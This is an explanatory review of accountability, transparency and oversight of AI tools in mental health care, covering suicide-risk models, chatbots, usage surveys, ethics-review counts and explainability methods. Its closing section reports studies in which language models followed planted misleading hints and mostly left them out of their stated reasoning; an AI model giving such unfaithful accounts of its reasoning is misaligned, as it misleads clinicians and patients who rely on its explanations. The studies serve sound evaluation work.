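# Accountability, transparency and human oversight of AI in mental health care

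## The tools, the people involved and the basic terms

Artificial intelligence in mental health care means software that assesses, predicts, monitors, documents or treats mental distress. The term "AI mental-health tool" covers both software run by a hospital and software that a person opens on a phone. The idea dates back to 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, but the range of uses is recent. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health* (Alhalawany, Khatatbeh and Jawkhab, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found tools for diagnosis, risk prediction, treatment planning, symptom monitoring and psychological support. Many were still experimental and had been tested little on patients outside the group used to develop them.

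Each tool has a developer and a patient or other user. There may also be a clinician who works with the tool and a manager who approved it, or there may be nobody between the developer and the user. For any tool, it helps to ask what information goes in, what comes out and who acts on the output.

### Four kinds of tool

A prediction model turns records or sensor data into a risk score or a recommendation about one person. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used one called REACH VET since 2017 to find patients at high risk of suicide. Asking patients directly had missed many who were at risk. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy from the VA's suicide prevention office, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts.

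REACH VET uses 61 variables from the electronic health record. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) lists recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions, the number of recent emergency visits, and diagnoses such as depression or bipolar disorder among them. Once a month, the system identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest scores. A coordinator opens the list on a dashboard and alerts each patient's clinician, who reconsiders the treatment, contacts the patient and records both steps.

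About 6,500 veterans are on the REACH VET list in a given month, and *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program* estimates that more than 89 of them would die by suicide over the following year. That is 39 times the rate for VA patients in general, but only about 1.4% of the people on the list. Most suicides in the VA are among patients who are not on the list. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped cut the model down from 381 variables, told Government Executive that the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk account for 2% to 3% of suicides in the VA. McCarthy reports more completed appointments and fewer documented suicide attempts among patients who entered the program, but no significant difference in deaths.

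Monitoring tools use data from phones and wearables, an approach researchers call digital phenotyping. They analyse movement, location, sleep, typing speed or heart rate, sometimes along with short mood questionnaires. They might estimate, for instance, that someone has been sleeping less and staying at home more, as they did before their last relapse. Who acts on this estimate varies a good deal, because the alert may reach a clinician, reach only the patient, or sit unread on a dashboard over a weekend. The data also differ from a health record because they include things the patient never decided to tell anyone.

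Tools for clinicians come in two main forms. A note-taking tool drafts a note from the audio of a session, which the clinician corrects and signs. Decision support uses the patient's record to suggest, for example, a diagnosis to consider or a drug to try, and the clinician can ignore the suggestion. These tools can overlap with prediction models. One VA project, for example, searches the clinical notes of veterans in specialist trauma care for signs of suicidal thinking, so it both reads notes and estimates risk. In all these cases the clinician is the one who acts, and the patient may not know that the software exists.

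Chatbots are the only kind of tool here that interacts directly with patients. In a scripted chatbot, developers write every reply in advance and the software selects among them, so the conversation is stiff but mostly predictable. A generative chatbot uses a large language model, which composes each new reply from patterns in a very large body of text, so nobody can read all its possible replies before release.

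Some generative chatbots are built specifically for psychological support, and these are therapy chatbots in the proper sense. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) examined 21 studies of them in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Therabot's developers further trained existing language models on expert-curated therapy transcripts and added a separate model that screens messages for crisis language. Limbic Care surrounds OpenAI's GPT-4 with other models that interpret what the user writes and detect emotional states. Clare R filters both incoming and outgoing messages, and its makers deliberately set the filter to flag too many for human review. Such review is unusual, since Olisaeloka and colleagues found limited human oversight across the studies as a whole.

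General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were not designed as therapy, though many people use them for it. They differ from tools built for mental health care more in what surrounds the model than in the model itself. Limbic Care, for example, uses GPT-4. A health-related purpose does not guarantee safety. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, 2025) describes Tessa, a "wellness" chatbot that gave harmful weight-loss tips to users with eating disorders before the US National Eating Disorders Association took it offline.

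### Inside a clinic and outside it

A clinician who uses a tool in someone's treatment has a professional duty to keep confidences, work competently, keep a record and respond to signs of danger, and a licensing body can hold them accountable if they do not. None of this applies when a person types the same words into ChatGPT at home, because nobody in the exchange is that person's clinician, though the company still has legal obligations to its customers. Writers on chatbot ethics have not settled whether a chatbot should inherit any of these duties, such as warning a third party whom a user threatens to hurt.

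Most of that writing covers chatbots used as part of treatment. Of the 101 articles that Rahsepar Meadi reviewed, 46 dealt only with this use, 44 with both treatment and independent use, and 10 only with independent use. Yet much actual use is independent, and some of it replaces care. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports a survey for the British mental health charity in which 60% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health had done so instead of seeking more formal support. About a third of that group preferred the chatbot, and nearly a fifth could not get formal support. The charity's safeguarding team had received no concerns about AI before 2026, but since January of that year such concerns have made up nearly a tenth of the total.

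The two settings also overlap, because the same person may use both. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to ask a chatbot about it too. Of all the young users in the survey, 63% had told no one about their use. A clinic that has never bought a chatbot may therefore have many patients who use one.

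### How many people use chatbots for psychological support

Estimates of how many adults use AI for emotional support or mental health advice range from a tenth to more than a third, and most of the variation seems to come from differences in what pollsters asked. In February 2026, 10% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, began polling a day after Pew finished and asked about a broader activity. It found that 16% of adults had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year. Only 9% said they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's figure. Others had looked up symptoms or compared treatments.

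Reported use varies more with age than with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share who say they get emotional support from AI at 20% of adults under 30 and 2% of those 65 and over. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, RAND found that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million people, and close to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. Use also varies with insurance. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Of all the adults who had used it this way, 42% later followed up with a mental health professional, but the sample included only 234 such users, so the margin of error is eight points either way.

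British estimates also depend on the question asked. Duffy, Clark and MacAskill (2026), in *The use of AI in UK healthcare*, found that 10% of the public had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional. The poll behind Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* produced a figure of 37%, but it counted any use of a chatbot to support "mental health or wellbeing". The 31% in Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) is a share of people who already use language models regularly, and it includes asking for help with decisions. One in ten adults is the safer estimate for emotional support in the narrow sense, and the share is roughly double among young people.

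OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have been having such conversations. This figure is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as an exact count, because OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method change the estimate.

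### An invented clinic

The medical director of a hypothetical outpatient clinic with 10,000 adult patients is considering two purchases. One is a suicide-risk prediction model that would send a nurse a monthly list of patients to call. The other is a purpose-built generative chatbot for use between sessions.

Suicide is too rare for the clinic to test its prediction model by counting deaths. If it flagged the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, like the VA, the list would hold ten people, and at the VA's rate one of them would die by suicide about every seven years. The clinic therefore predicts a more common outcome, hospital treatment for self-harm or a suicide attempt. Suppose 200 of its patients (2%) will need that treatment in the coming year.

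Suppose also that the model has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it flags 60% of those 200 people, and a specificity of 93%, meaning that it leaves unflagged 93% of the other 9,800. These numbers are made up but not flattering or harsh: *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. Over the year the arithmetic goes like this:

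- The model flags 120 of the 200 patients who will come to harm, and misses 80.
- It also flags 7% of the other 9,800, which is 686 people.
- The nurse therefore has 806 people to call, and about 15% of them (roughly one in seven) are people the model was meant to find.

The estimates for the chatbot are rougher. If 2,000 patients signed up and they resembled ChatGPT's users overall, 0.15% of them, or three people, would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. The true number is probably higher because these are psychiatric patients. The chatbot runs day and night, but the clinic's staff answer the telephone only on weekdays from nine to five.

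### Four terms that people run together

Writers in this field often use interpretability, transparency and accountability as if they were one virtue. A definition that Rahsepar Meadi quotes makes explicability "the capacity to make processes and outcomes visible (transparent) and understandable", which joins two things that can come apart. It is worth keeping them separate:

- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can see how a system reached an output. Reviews also call it explainability or explicability.
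- Transparency is disclosure of what a system is, what data it uses, how it was tested and where it fails.
- Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain an outcome, correct it and bear its consequences.
- Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, change, stop or follow up what the system does. It comes in degrees, from approving every output to reviewing a sample afterwards.

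The clinic's risk model could have any one of these properties and lack the rest. For example, it could be a simple checklist that gives points for a past suicide attempt and for a recent discharge from hospital. Anyone could add up the points and see why a patient scored nine, so the model would be interpretable. It would still lack transparency if the supplier refused to disclose where the points came from or how many people the checklist misses. It would lack human oversight if letters went out automatically to everyone who scored above eight, and accountability if the contract made nobody responsible for the result.

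If the checklist were replaced by a neural network with a long public document on its training data, test results and known failures, the clinic would have transparency, but no one could work out from the document why this patient is on the list. If the supplier kept the system secret and let it run unattended, but signed a contract to investigate every complaint, correct errors and pay compensation, there would be accountability without transparency or oversight. With oversight alone, the nurse could remove any name from the list, but she would see no reasons or test results, and if she removed the wrong person, the clinic and the supplier would each blame the other.

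In practice, accountability, transparency and human oversight depend on one another. The supplier with the secret network can explain how it chose and tested the model but may not be able to explain why the model missed a particular patient, so it is less accountable than the contract suggests. The nurse can overrule the list, but she has very little information on which to base that decision.

### Four principles for judging a tool

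Medical ethics commonly relies on four principles to judge whether using a tool is right, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Autonomy means that people make their own decisions about their care, with the information they need. Beneficence means that care should do the patient good. Nonmaleficence means that those who provide care should avoid causing harm. Justice means that benefits, risks and costs should be shared fairly among people.

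The principles have no set order of priority, and they conflict when the clinic decides whom to call from its list of 806 names. Beneficence is a reason to call everyone, since 120 of those people are on course for serious harm. But the other 686 would get a worrying call about suicide because of a false alarm. None of the 806 asked for a risk score, and the calls would take up time the nurse could spend on other patients.

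## Which concerns recur in the reviews, and what the counts mean

Reviews of AI tools in mental health care, such as risk models and chatbots, raise much the same concerns, chiefly privacy, safety, bias, accountability and transparency. This agreement doesn't establish that these are the largest dangers. Nor can they be reliably ranked by how many articles mention each, because the number of articles about a danger depends on more than how serious it is.

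### Ten themes in 101 articles

The most detailed count comes from Rahsepar Meadi's scoping review of the ethics of chatbots that act as therapists. A scoping review systematically searches a literature and maps what it discusses, without pooling the results into one estimate. In September 2024 the review team searched seven databases covering medicine, psychology, philosophy and computing, and found 1,510 separate records, of which 35 qualified. The team added 66 articles from exploratory searches and from the reference lists of articles it already had, for a total of 101. Nearly all of them date from 2018 or later.

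The team created a theme whenever more than two articles raised a similar concern, and ended up with ten. An article could count towards several themes, and on average counted towards just over three. For nine of the ten, the team also reported how many articles mention the concern only briefly, so readers can subtract those from the count.

| Theme | What it includes | Articles (share of 101) | Brief mentions | Articles left |
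|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | Leaks, sale of data, weak legal protection | 62 (61.4%) | 25 | 37 |
| Safety and harm | Poor response to crises, bad advice, dependence | 52 (51.5%) | 0 | 52 |
| Justice | Bias, unequal access, patients whom nobody believes | 41 (40.6%) | 12 | 29 |
| Effectiveness | Thin evidence, overstated claims | 38 (37.6%) | 7 | 31 |
| Responsibility and accountability | Who answers for what a chatbot does | 31 (30.7%) | 12 | 19 |
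| Empathy and humanness | Simulated compassion, lack of human contact | 29 (28.7%) | 1 | 28 |
| Explicability, transparency and trust | Opaque algorithms, undisclosed limits | 26 (25.7%) | 10 | 16 |
| Anthropomorphism and deception | Users who take the software for a person | 24 (23.8%) | 5 | 19 |
| Health workers' jobs | Replacement, loss of standing | 16 (15.8%) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Autonomy | Pressure, manipulation, less shared decision-making | 12 (11.9%) | 4 | 8 |

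The subtraction changes the order. Privacy drops from 62 articles to 37, and safety, which keeps all 52 of its articles, moves into first place. Empathy loses only one article, which brings it almost level with justice. Accountability and explicability each lose nearly two-fifths of their articles, which means that many writers say these two matter without elaborating.

The count of zero brief mentions for safety needs some caution, though, because the team treated a safety article as more than a brief mention if it specified a type of harm, and all 52 did. A sentence about suicidal users would presumably have been enough, whereas an article on privacy had to explore the subject further. If more than 15 of the 52 safety articles were as thin as the brief mentions of privacy, privacy would rank first again. Safety and privacy are probably the two most discussed themes by any method of counting,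 but their order depends on the method.

The most common safety concern, raised in 20 articles, was how a chatbot would respond to a crisis or a suicidal user. Rahsepar Meadi recounts a case from one of these articles, in which a tester posed as a child and told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot replied that it was sorry, and that the message showed how much the child cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". Other articles dealt with harmful advice, or with people coming to depend on a chatbot because it is always available.

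Effectiveness rises to third place in the recount, and it deserves more notice than it usually gets in lists of ethical concerns, because a tool that does not help patients has no benefit to justify its risks. In one of the 101 articles, Skorburg and Yam looked at four meta-analyses and found negligible or no effects in comparisons with active control groups. Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more positive in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of 31 reviews. They report small to moderate short-term improvements in depressive symptoms among chatbot users, but the gains varied with the comparison group and few studies followed anyone for more than 12 weeks.

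Autonomy comes last of the ten themes largely because of how the team defined them. They counted a concern under autonomy only if it did not already fit another theme, such as privacy or deception. *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, a scoping review of 227 articles on medicine in general, instead sorted everything under the four principles of medical ethics. Autonomy came up in 130 of those articles, or 57%, about as often as each of the other three principles. That share is almost five times the share among articles on therapy chatbots, but the gap probably comes more from how the reviews sorted concerns than from how much the writers care about autonomy. Consent is not one of the ten themes, although many of the chatbot articles discuss it under privacy or autonomy.

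### Why the same concerns keep coming back

Some of the agreement comes from counting the same opinion more than once. Of the 101 articles in Rahsepar Meadi's review, 22 are themselves reviews. They repeat concerns from earlier articles, some of which are probably also among the 101. Collecting articles from reference lists adds to the problem, since writers tend to cite people who share their interests. At least ten of the 101 come from the May 2023 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. One is an article on whether a therapy chatbot is a tool or an agent, and the other nine are three-page pieces on conversational AI in therapy, including one by Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues. These ten count as much as ten independent investigations.

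Only about a tenth of the articles report empirical research (the team gives the number as 11 in one place and 10 in another). The totals therefore mostly reflect problems that scholars expect, and much less those that anyone has observed. Other reviews also draw on few empirical studies. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (Doukas, Galanis and colleagues, 2026) covers 62 sources about tailoring psychiatric care with genetic, brain-imaging and phone data: 29 reviews, 22 conceptual articles or commentaries, 8 original empirical studies and 3 doctoral theses.

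A concern can pass from one publication to the next through introductions. *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, a review of 92 studies by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), lists "bias, privacy, and accountability" as unresolved in its introduction and credits three earlier reviews for this. This is normal, since introductions are supposed to report what others have found, but someone who later counts the articles that mention accountability may well include this one.

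Writers also start from the same headings. Anyone who organises an article by the four principles of medical ethics will write something about autonomy and justice, even if there is little to report. Very similar lists of concerns also appear outside patient care. *Ethical considerations for teaching with artificial intelligence*, a scoping review on medical education, found privacy in 65% of articles and accountability in 30%, compared with Rahsepar Meadi's 61% and 31%. The match may be partly luck, because the two teams defined their categories differently. Still, the figures are so close that a fair part of both sets probably comes from general discussion of AI rather than concerns specific to teaching or mental health care.

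Poor reviews are unlikely to explain the agreement. In *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in dementia research*, Ko and Cho (2026) examined 18 reviews of AI in dementia care and found that privacy and bias were still central themes after they set aside the eight weakest. The agreement could still come from shared sources, because careful and careless reviewers can draw on the same articles. Ko and Cho also found that data governance and environmental damage were hard to place under the four principles.

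### What the other reviews add

In *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology*, Gooding and Kariotis (2021) identified 1,078 studies that applied algorithms in mental health, narrowed these to 132 empirical papers, and looked for the legal and ethical issues those papers raised. According to Rahsepar Meadi's summary, they found little attention to algorithmic accountability and little involvement of people who use mental health services.

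Three years later, Rahsepar Meadi's team found 31 articles on accountability. I suspect the difference is due more to how the reviews selected papers than to a rise in concern. Gooding and Kariotis read papers by people who apply the technology, while Rahsepar Meadi's team chose articles because they discussed ethics. If so, the researchers who work most closely with the tools write the least about who is accountable for them.

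By 2026 reviews routinely listed accountability as a concern but gave little detail about it. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues found that reviews commonly discussed privacy and bias but did not consistently specify who is accountable, how tools are monitored after release, or how crises are escalated to a person. Alhalawany and colleagues name privacy, bias, transparency, accountability and safety as the main governance challenges in their 88 studies, but give no count for each. They found wide agreement on the principles and open questions about legal liability and regulation. Most of the recommendations they collected came from conceptual and policy papers, with little prospective testing of whether the proposed safeguards work.

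Doukas and colleagues argue that the field has plenty of "catalogues of concern" but too few attempts to decide what should happen when two concerns conflict. They point out that everyone endorses equity, yet the most seriously ill people are also the most likely to refuse the new tools. A service that respects every refusal could therefore worsen the inequity it hoped to reduce. Counting mentions of equity and autonomy would not help it choose between them.

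Some counts deserve little trust. In *Sustainability of AI-Assisted Mental Health Intervention*, Espino Carrasco, Palomino Alcántara and colleagues (2025) placed 30 of 62 studies under ethics, the largest of their four categories. But they report assessing 210 full texts and excluding 95, which should leave 115 studies, not 62. They also searched the databases between 15 and 20 January 2025, yet 16 of their studies date from 2025, more than from any other year. Checks like these take a few minutes and are worth making before quoting a percentage from a review.

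### Why mental health care sharpens the concerns

Only part of the list comes from general discussion of AI. Some features of mental health care make several of these concerns more serious than in most of medicine, and Doukas and colleagues begin with how clinicians make a diagnosis. A radiologist can compare a program's reading with the scan, and sometimes later with a biopsy. Psychiatry has few objective tests of this kind, so clinicians rely mostly on what patients say and how they behave.

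Privacy affects the quality of assessment, because a patient who fears a leak may hold something back, leaving both the clinician and the software with a less complete account. The software's errors are also harder to catch, because its output is usually judged against another person's interpretation of the same symptoms. Bias can carry over from past diagnoses. If clinicians have tended to misread a particular group of patients, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to repeat the mistake.

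Stigma makes a data leak more harmful, since a psychiatric diagnosis can affect someone's job, schooling or friendships in a way that a broken wrist does not. Stigma can also reduce patients' credibility, so staff may treat a patient's objection to a risk score as a symptom.

Compulsion is another concern, because many countries allow hospitals to detain some psychiatric patients and treat them without consent. Detained patients cannot avoid a piece of medical software by going elsewhere, as most people can with some inconvenience. A high score from the software might also have contributed to their detention. Doukas and colleagues cite many patients' compromised self-determination as one reason ethical problems are sharper in psychiatry than in other fields.

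Finally, the relationship with a therapist is part of the treatment. Patients in other fields also fear losing human contact. The scoping review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* included eight studies that reported concerns about AI. In seven of them, patients worried about the quality of care, including shorter appointments and less communication, and in five they worried about a weaker relationship with their doctor. Chemotherapy can still shrink a tumour when the patient's relationship with the oncologist is poor, but in psychotherapy a worse relationship may well mean a worse result.

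### Whether clinicians and patients name the same concerns

In *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, Hudson, Phan and Randall (2026) reviewed 35 studies of mental health clinicians, nearly all surveys or interviews and most from 2024 or later. The most prominent worry was the lack of rules about data privacy, for which they cite 11 of the studies. Clinicians also worried about unsafe or inaccurate output, people trusting AI too much, and the therapeutic relationship.

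Clinicians disagreed about bias. Hudson and colleagues cite four studies in which clinicians feared biased or discriminatory output, and three in which they thought AI might make decisions less biased. Their concern about accountability was more personal than in the ethics literature, because they wanted to know whether they themselves would be blamed for harm. They also raised practical matters that have no heading among Rahsepar Meadi's ten themes, such as their own lack of training and whether a tool would fit into a working day.

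Familiar headings can influence interview studies too. For *There is a Place for it*, Alotaibi and Sas (2026) interviewed 18 British practitioners, mostly counsellors and psychotherapists, and 12 of them raised the storage and security of personal data or the risk of breaches. But before answering any questions, every participant heard a ten-minute presentation that named biased algorithms and privacy as key challenges. The researchers then sorted the ethical concerns under the four principles, apparently inconsistently, since they put transparency under beneficence in their account of the method and under autonomy in their results.

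The practitioners' other concerns are more informative because the presentation apparently did not suggest them. Seven practitioners doubted that a system would have enough data, or that its decisions would be valid. One pointed out that a client can say "I'm happy" while crying, and that the written words would not show the crying. Five feared that therapy would lose human intuition.

In free-text answers to the survey *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*, clinicians raised similar worries about data breaches, inadequate consent, software without empathy, and recommendations that ignore a patient's culture. One respondent expected someone with money to eventually buy a company that owns such software and use it "in a deeply violating way".

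Rahsepar Meadi found patients' views underrepresented in the literature, and the more direct evidence of those views comes largely from interviews with small groups. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, one participant fully trusted health care providers to keep information private but did not know how to trust AI to do the same. Other participants feared data theft or wondered what would happen to recordings of them.

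*Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* reports that participants welcomed easier access to support, but that patients still preferred human involvement. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* reports young people's views on using AI in the short supportive messages that services send after a suicidal crisis. Several wanted messages from AI to be clearly identified. One compared undisclosed AI to a cardboard cutout in place of a person, and thought that discovering it would make someone feel even more alone.

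*A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* reports the least prompted answers. In that study, 85 university students described their main concerns about talking to an AI, with no list to choose from. They mentioned limited empathy, doubtful accuracy and privacy, which suggests that people raise some of the standard concerns even when nobody lists them. The evidence is weak because the participants were students rather than patients and the researchers did no formal coding.

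Privacy and the loss of human contact come up in all these groups. Concerns about bias and accountability come mainly from scholars and, less consistently, from clinicians. This does not make them less important, because what people worry about depends partly on what they can notice. Someone who uses a chatbot sees only their own conversations and cannot tell that it gives worse answers to people who write in another dialect. Few people ask who is accountable until something has gone wrong.

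Empathy's sixth place, by contrast, probably understates how much it matters to the people affected. Rahsepar Meadi observes that the lack of humanness came up mainly in empirical studies of those people, and only about a tenth of the 101 articles are empirical.

### How far a buyer can rely on a count

An article count measures how much attention a concern has received. Rahsepar Meadi's figures show the medical director which questions scholars thought worth raising up to September 2024, and which they tended to raise without pursuing. These questions make a decent checklist for a first meeting with a supplier, and the recount suggests which to press hardest. A supplier will have a prepared answer on accountability, so it is more useful to ask whom to call when the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice.

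The counts can't be used to estimate how often a harm occurs. That would require the number of incidents divided by the number of people or conversations in which one could have occurred. The 62 articles on privacy might rest on hundreds of breaches or on none. The counts don't measure severity either, because an article counts once whether it deals with an irritating reply or a death. Articles are also counted whether or not they share the concern. Some of those under empathy argue that imitation may be good enough, and some writers on suicide think that chatbots could reduce suicidal thoughts.

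Alotaibi and Sas warn against reading the number of passages on a topic as a measure of how much it matters, and their interviews illustrate why. Of the 981 passages they tagged as concerning the value of AI in practice, 543 were about treatment and only 63 about diagnosis. Yet practitioners resisted AI most strongly in diagnosis, because they did not want software to diagnose anyone without a clinician's oversight. Perhaps they said little about AI's value in diagnosis because they saw little value in it.

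New harms also have low counts at first. Ko and Cho mention "AI psychosis", the idea that long exchanges with a chatbot might trigger or strengthen a distorted perception of reality. It has no heading of its own among the ten themes, but a clinic that plans to offer a chatbot to psychiatric patients has good reason to ask about it.

For the invented clinic, the estimates in the previous section are a better guide to priorities than the number of articles on each concern. About three chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and some will do so at night or at weekends, when nobody is there to respond. The director should decide how to handle those cases before signing a contract.

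## Checking whether a decision can be explained and challenged

A supplier may be unable to explain why its software flagged one patient and not another, a problem reviewers call opacity. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, follows Jenna Burrell in describing three sources of opacity. A company may keep the workings secret, a user may lack the training to understand them, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. It helps to ask the supplier which source applies, because a contract can deal with secrecy and a course can deal with missing training, while only complexity calls for special methods of explanation.

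Clinicians need explanations because they have to justify their decisions. A psychiatrist who changes someone's medication or recommends detention must defend that to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps to a tribunal, and a high score from the software is a poor defence. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports that clinicians in HIV care also wanted to see why software had flagged a patient before they decided whether to act.

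Patients need reasons too, because a psychiatric label can affect them for years. A patient who is told only that their risk is "high" can't identify and dispute a specific error, such as a model counting an accidental overdose as a suicide attempt.

Errors are also hard to expose because psychiatry has few objective tests, and explaining a decision doesn't always help. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), a language model explained its ratings of post-traumatic stress, and three trained graduate students checked 359 claims from those explanations. They agreed moderately on whether the patient's words supported a claim. Their agreement on whether the model had judged the severity correctly was 0.038, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers dropped the question. Experienced clinicians might have agreed more. Still,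 a person can confirm that every quotation in an explanation is accurate and have no firm basis for saying that the score is wrong.

### A model simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow their calculations. Examples include decision trees, sets of rules, logistic regression and the points checklist described earlier for the invented clinic.

In a logistic regression, each fact about a patient multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed number. Suppose a clinic's model starts everyone at odds of 1 to 99, which is a risk of 1%. A past suicide attempt multiplies the odds by 6, and a recent discharge from hospital multiplies them by 3. A patient with both has odds of 18 to 99, or a risk of about 15%. If the recorded attempt was an accident, anyone with a calculator can remove the factor of 6 and see that the risk falls to about 3%. The patient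 can therefore check how much a disputed fact matters before challenging it.

A model's inputs have to be understandable, as well as its arithmetic. A regression that uses "past attempt" as an input makes sense to a nurse, but one that uses a statistical summary of typing rhythm may not, however simple the calculation. Being able to see the weight given to an input also does not show that the weight is right.

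A supplier can check whether a readable model is less accurate than a complex one by fitting both to the same patients and reporting both results. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* gives an accuracy of about 81% for decision trees that detect anxiety from wearables, and about 88% for neural networks that diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. These figures come from different conditions and different data, so the seven-point difference doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

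### An attribution calculated afterwards

When a model is too complex to interpret directly, developers often use a second method to explain a prediction after the model has made it. Feature attribution methods divide the predicted score among the model's inputs. SHAP, a common one, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the players who contributed to it.

Suppose the clinic's model is now a neural network, and consider two facts about one patient. The numbers are invented.

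| Facts available to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Past attempt only | 6% |
| Recent discharge only | 4% |
| Both | 12% |

If the past attempt goes in first, it adds 4 percentage points, and the discharge then adds 6. If the discharge goes in first, it adds 2 and the attempt then adds 8. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the attempt gets 6 points and the discharge gets 4. Added to the starting 2%, these make 12%. With dozens of variables, there are too many orders to try, so the software estimates the averages.

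The nurse would see "past attempt +6, recent discharge +4", which is useful but easy to misread. If the attempt turns out to be a mistake in the record, she might expect the risk to fall by 6 points, to 6%. In the table it falls to 4%, because the two facts together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra between them. A patient who disputes a fact needs someone to correct it and run the model again.

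Another method, LIME, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one on similar cases. Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. All three had similar accuracy, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have approximated them badly, and a doctor can't tell which from the highlighted scan. Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction, a problem that *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* explored with critical care clinicians in Australia.

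Putting an explanation into plain language can make it misleading. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* gives the example of telling a patient that "Your sleeping patterns accounted for 60%" of a depression prediction. This sounds as if sleep caused the depression, but the figure describes only how the model reached its prediction. A parent with a newborn could fairly object that the sleep data were correct but the conclusion was wrong.

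### A language model's stated reasons

Chatbots and other tools built on language models can give fluent reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also generated text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can be medically sound and still unfaithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that no checklist of good reasoning can detect an unfaithful explanation, because a checklist covers only what the model stated. A tester has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

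Several teams have used general medical exam questions to test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it cites. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. The team then blanked out the quoted parts one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models, most of them open. Removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, but only 19.2% of the time when the concept was a symptom, and symptoms are most of the evidence a psychiatrist has.

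These figures probably exaggerate the problem. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so deleting one may not change the answer even if the model used them all. Bolla and colleagues report that models with more consistent answers did worse on their test, and they warn against taking consistency as a sign of sound reasoning. But a model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes change its answer after a deletion by chance, and the test counts that as evidence that the deleted concept mattered.

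Planting a misleading hint is a better test, because the tester knows what the influence was. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the three models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Following an explicit hint from a user isn't very surprising, but leaving it out of the explanation is a problem. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it only about half the time.

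Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, ran a much larger version with 8,627 questions. They added a single sentence that either gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer or simply asserted that the answer was right. The assertion misled all three models more often than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after false evidence. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its visible answers did not mention the assertion.

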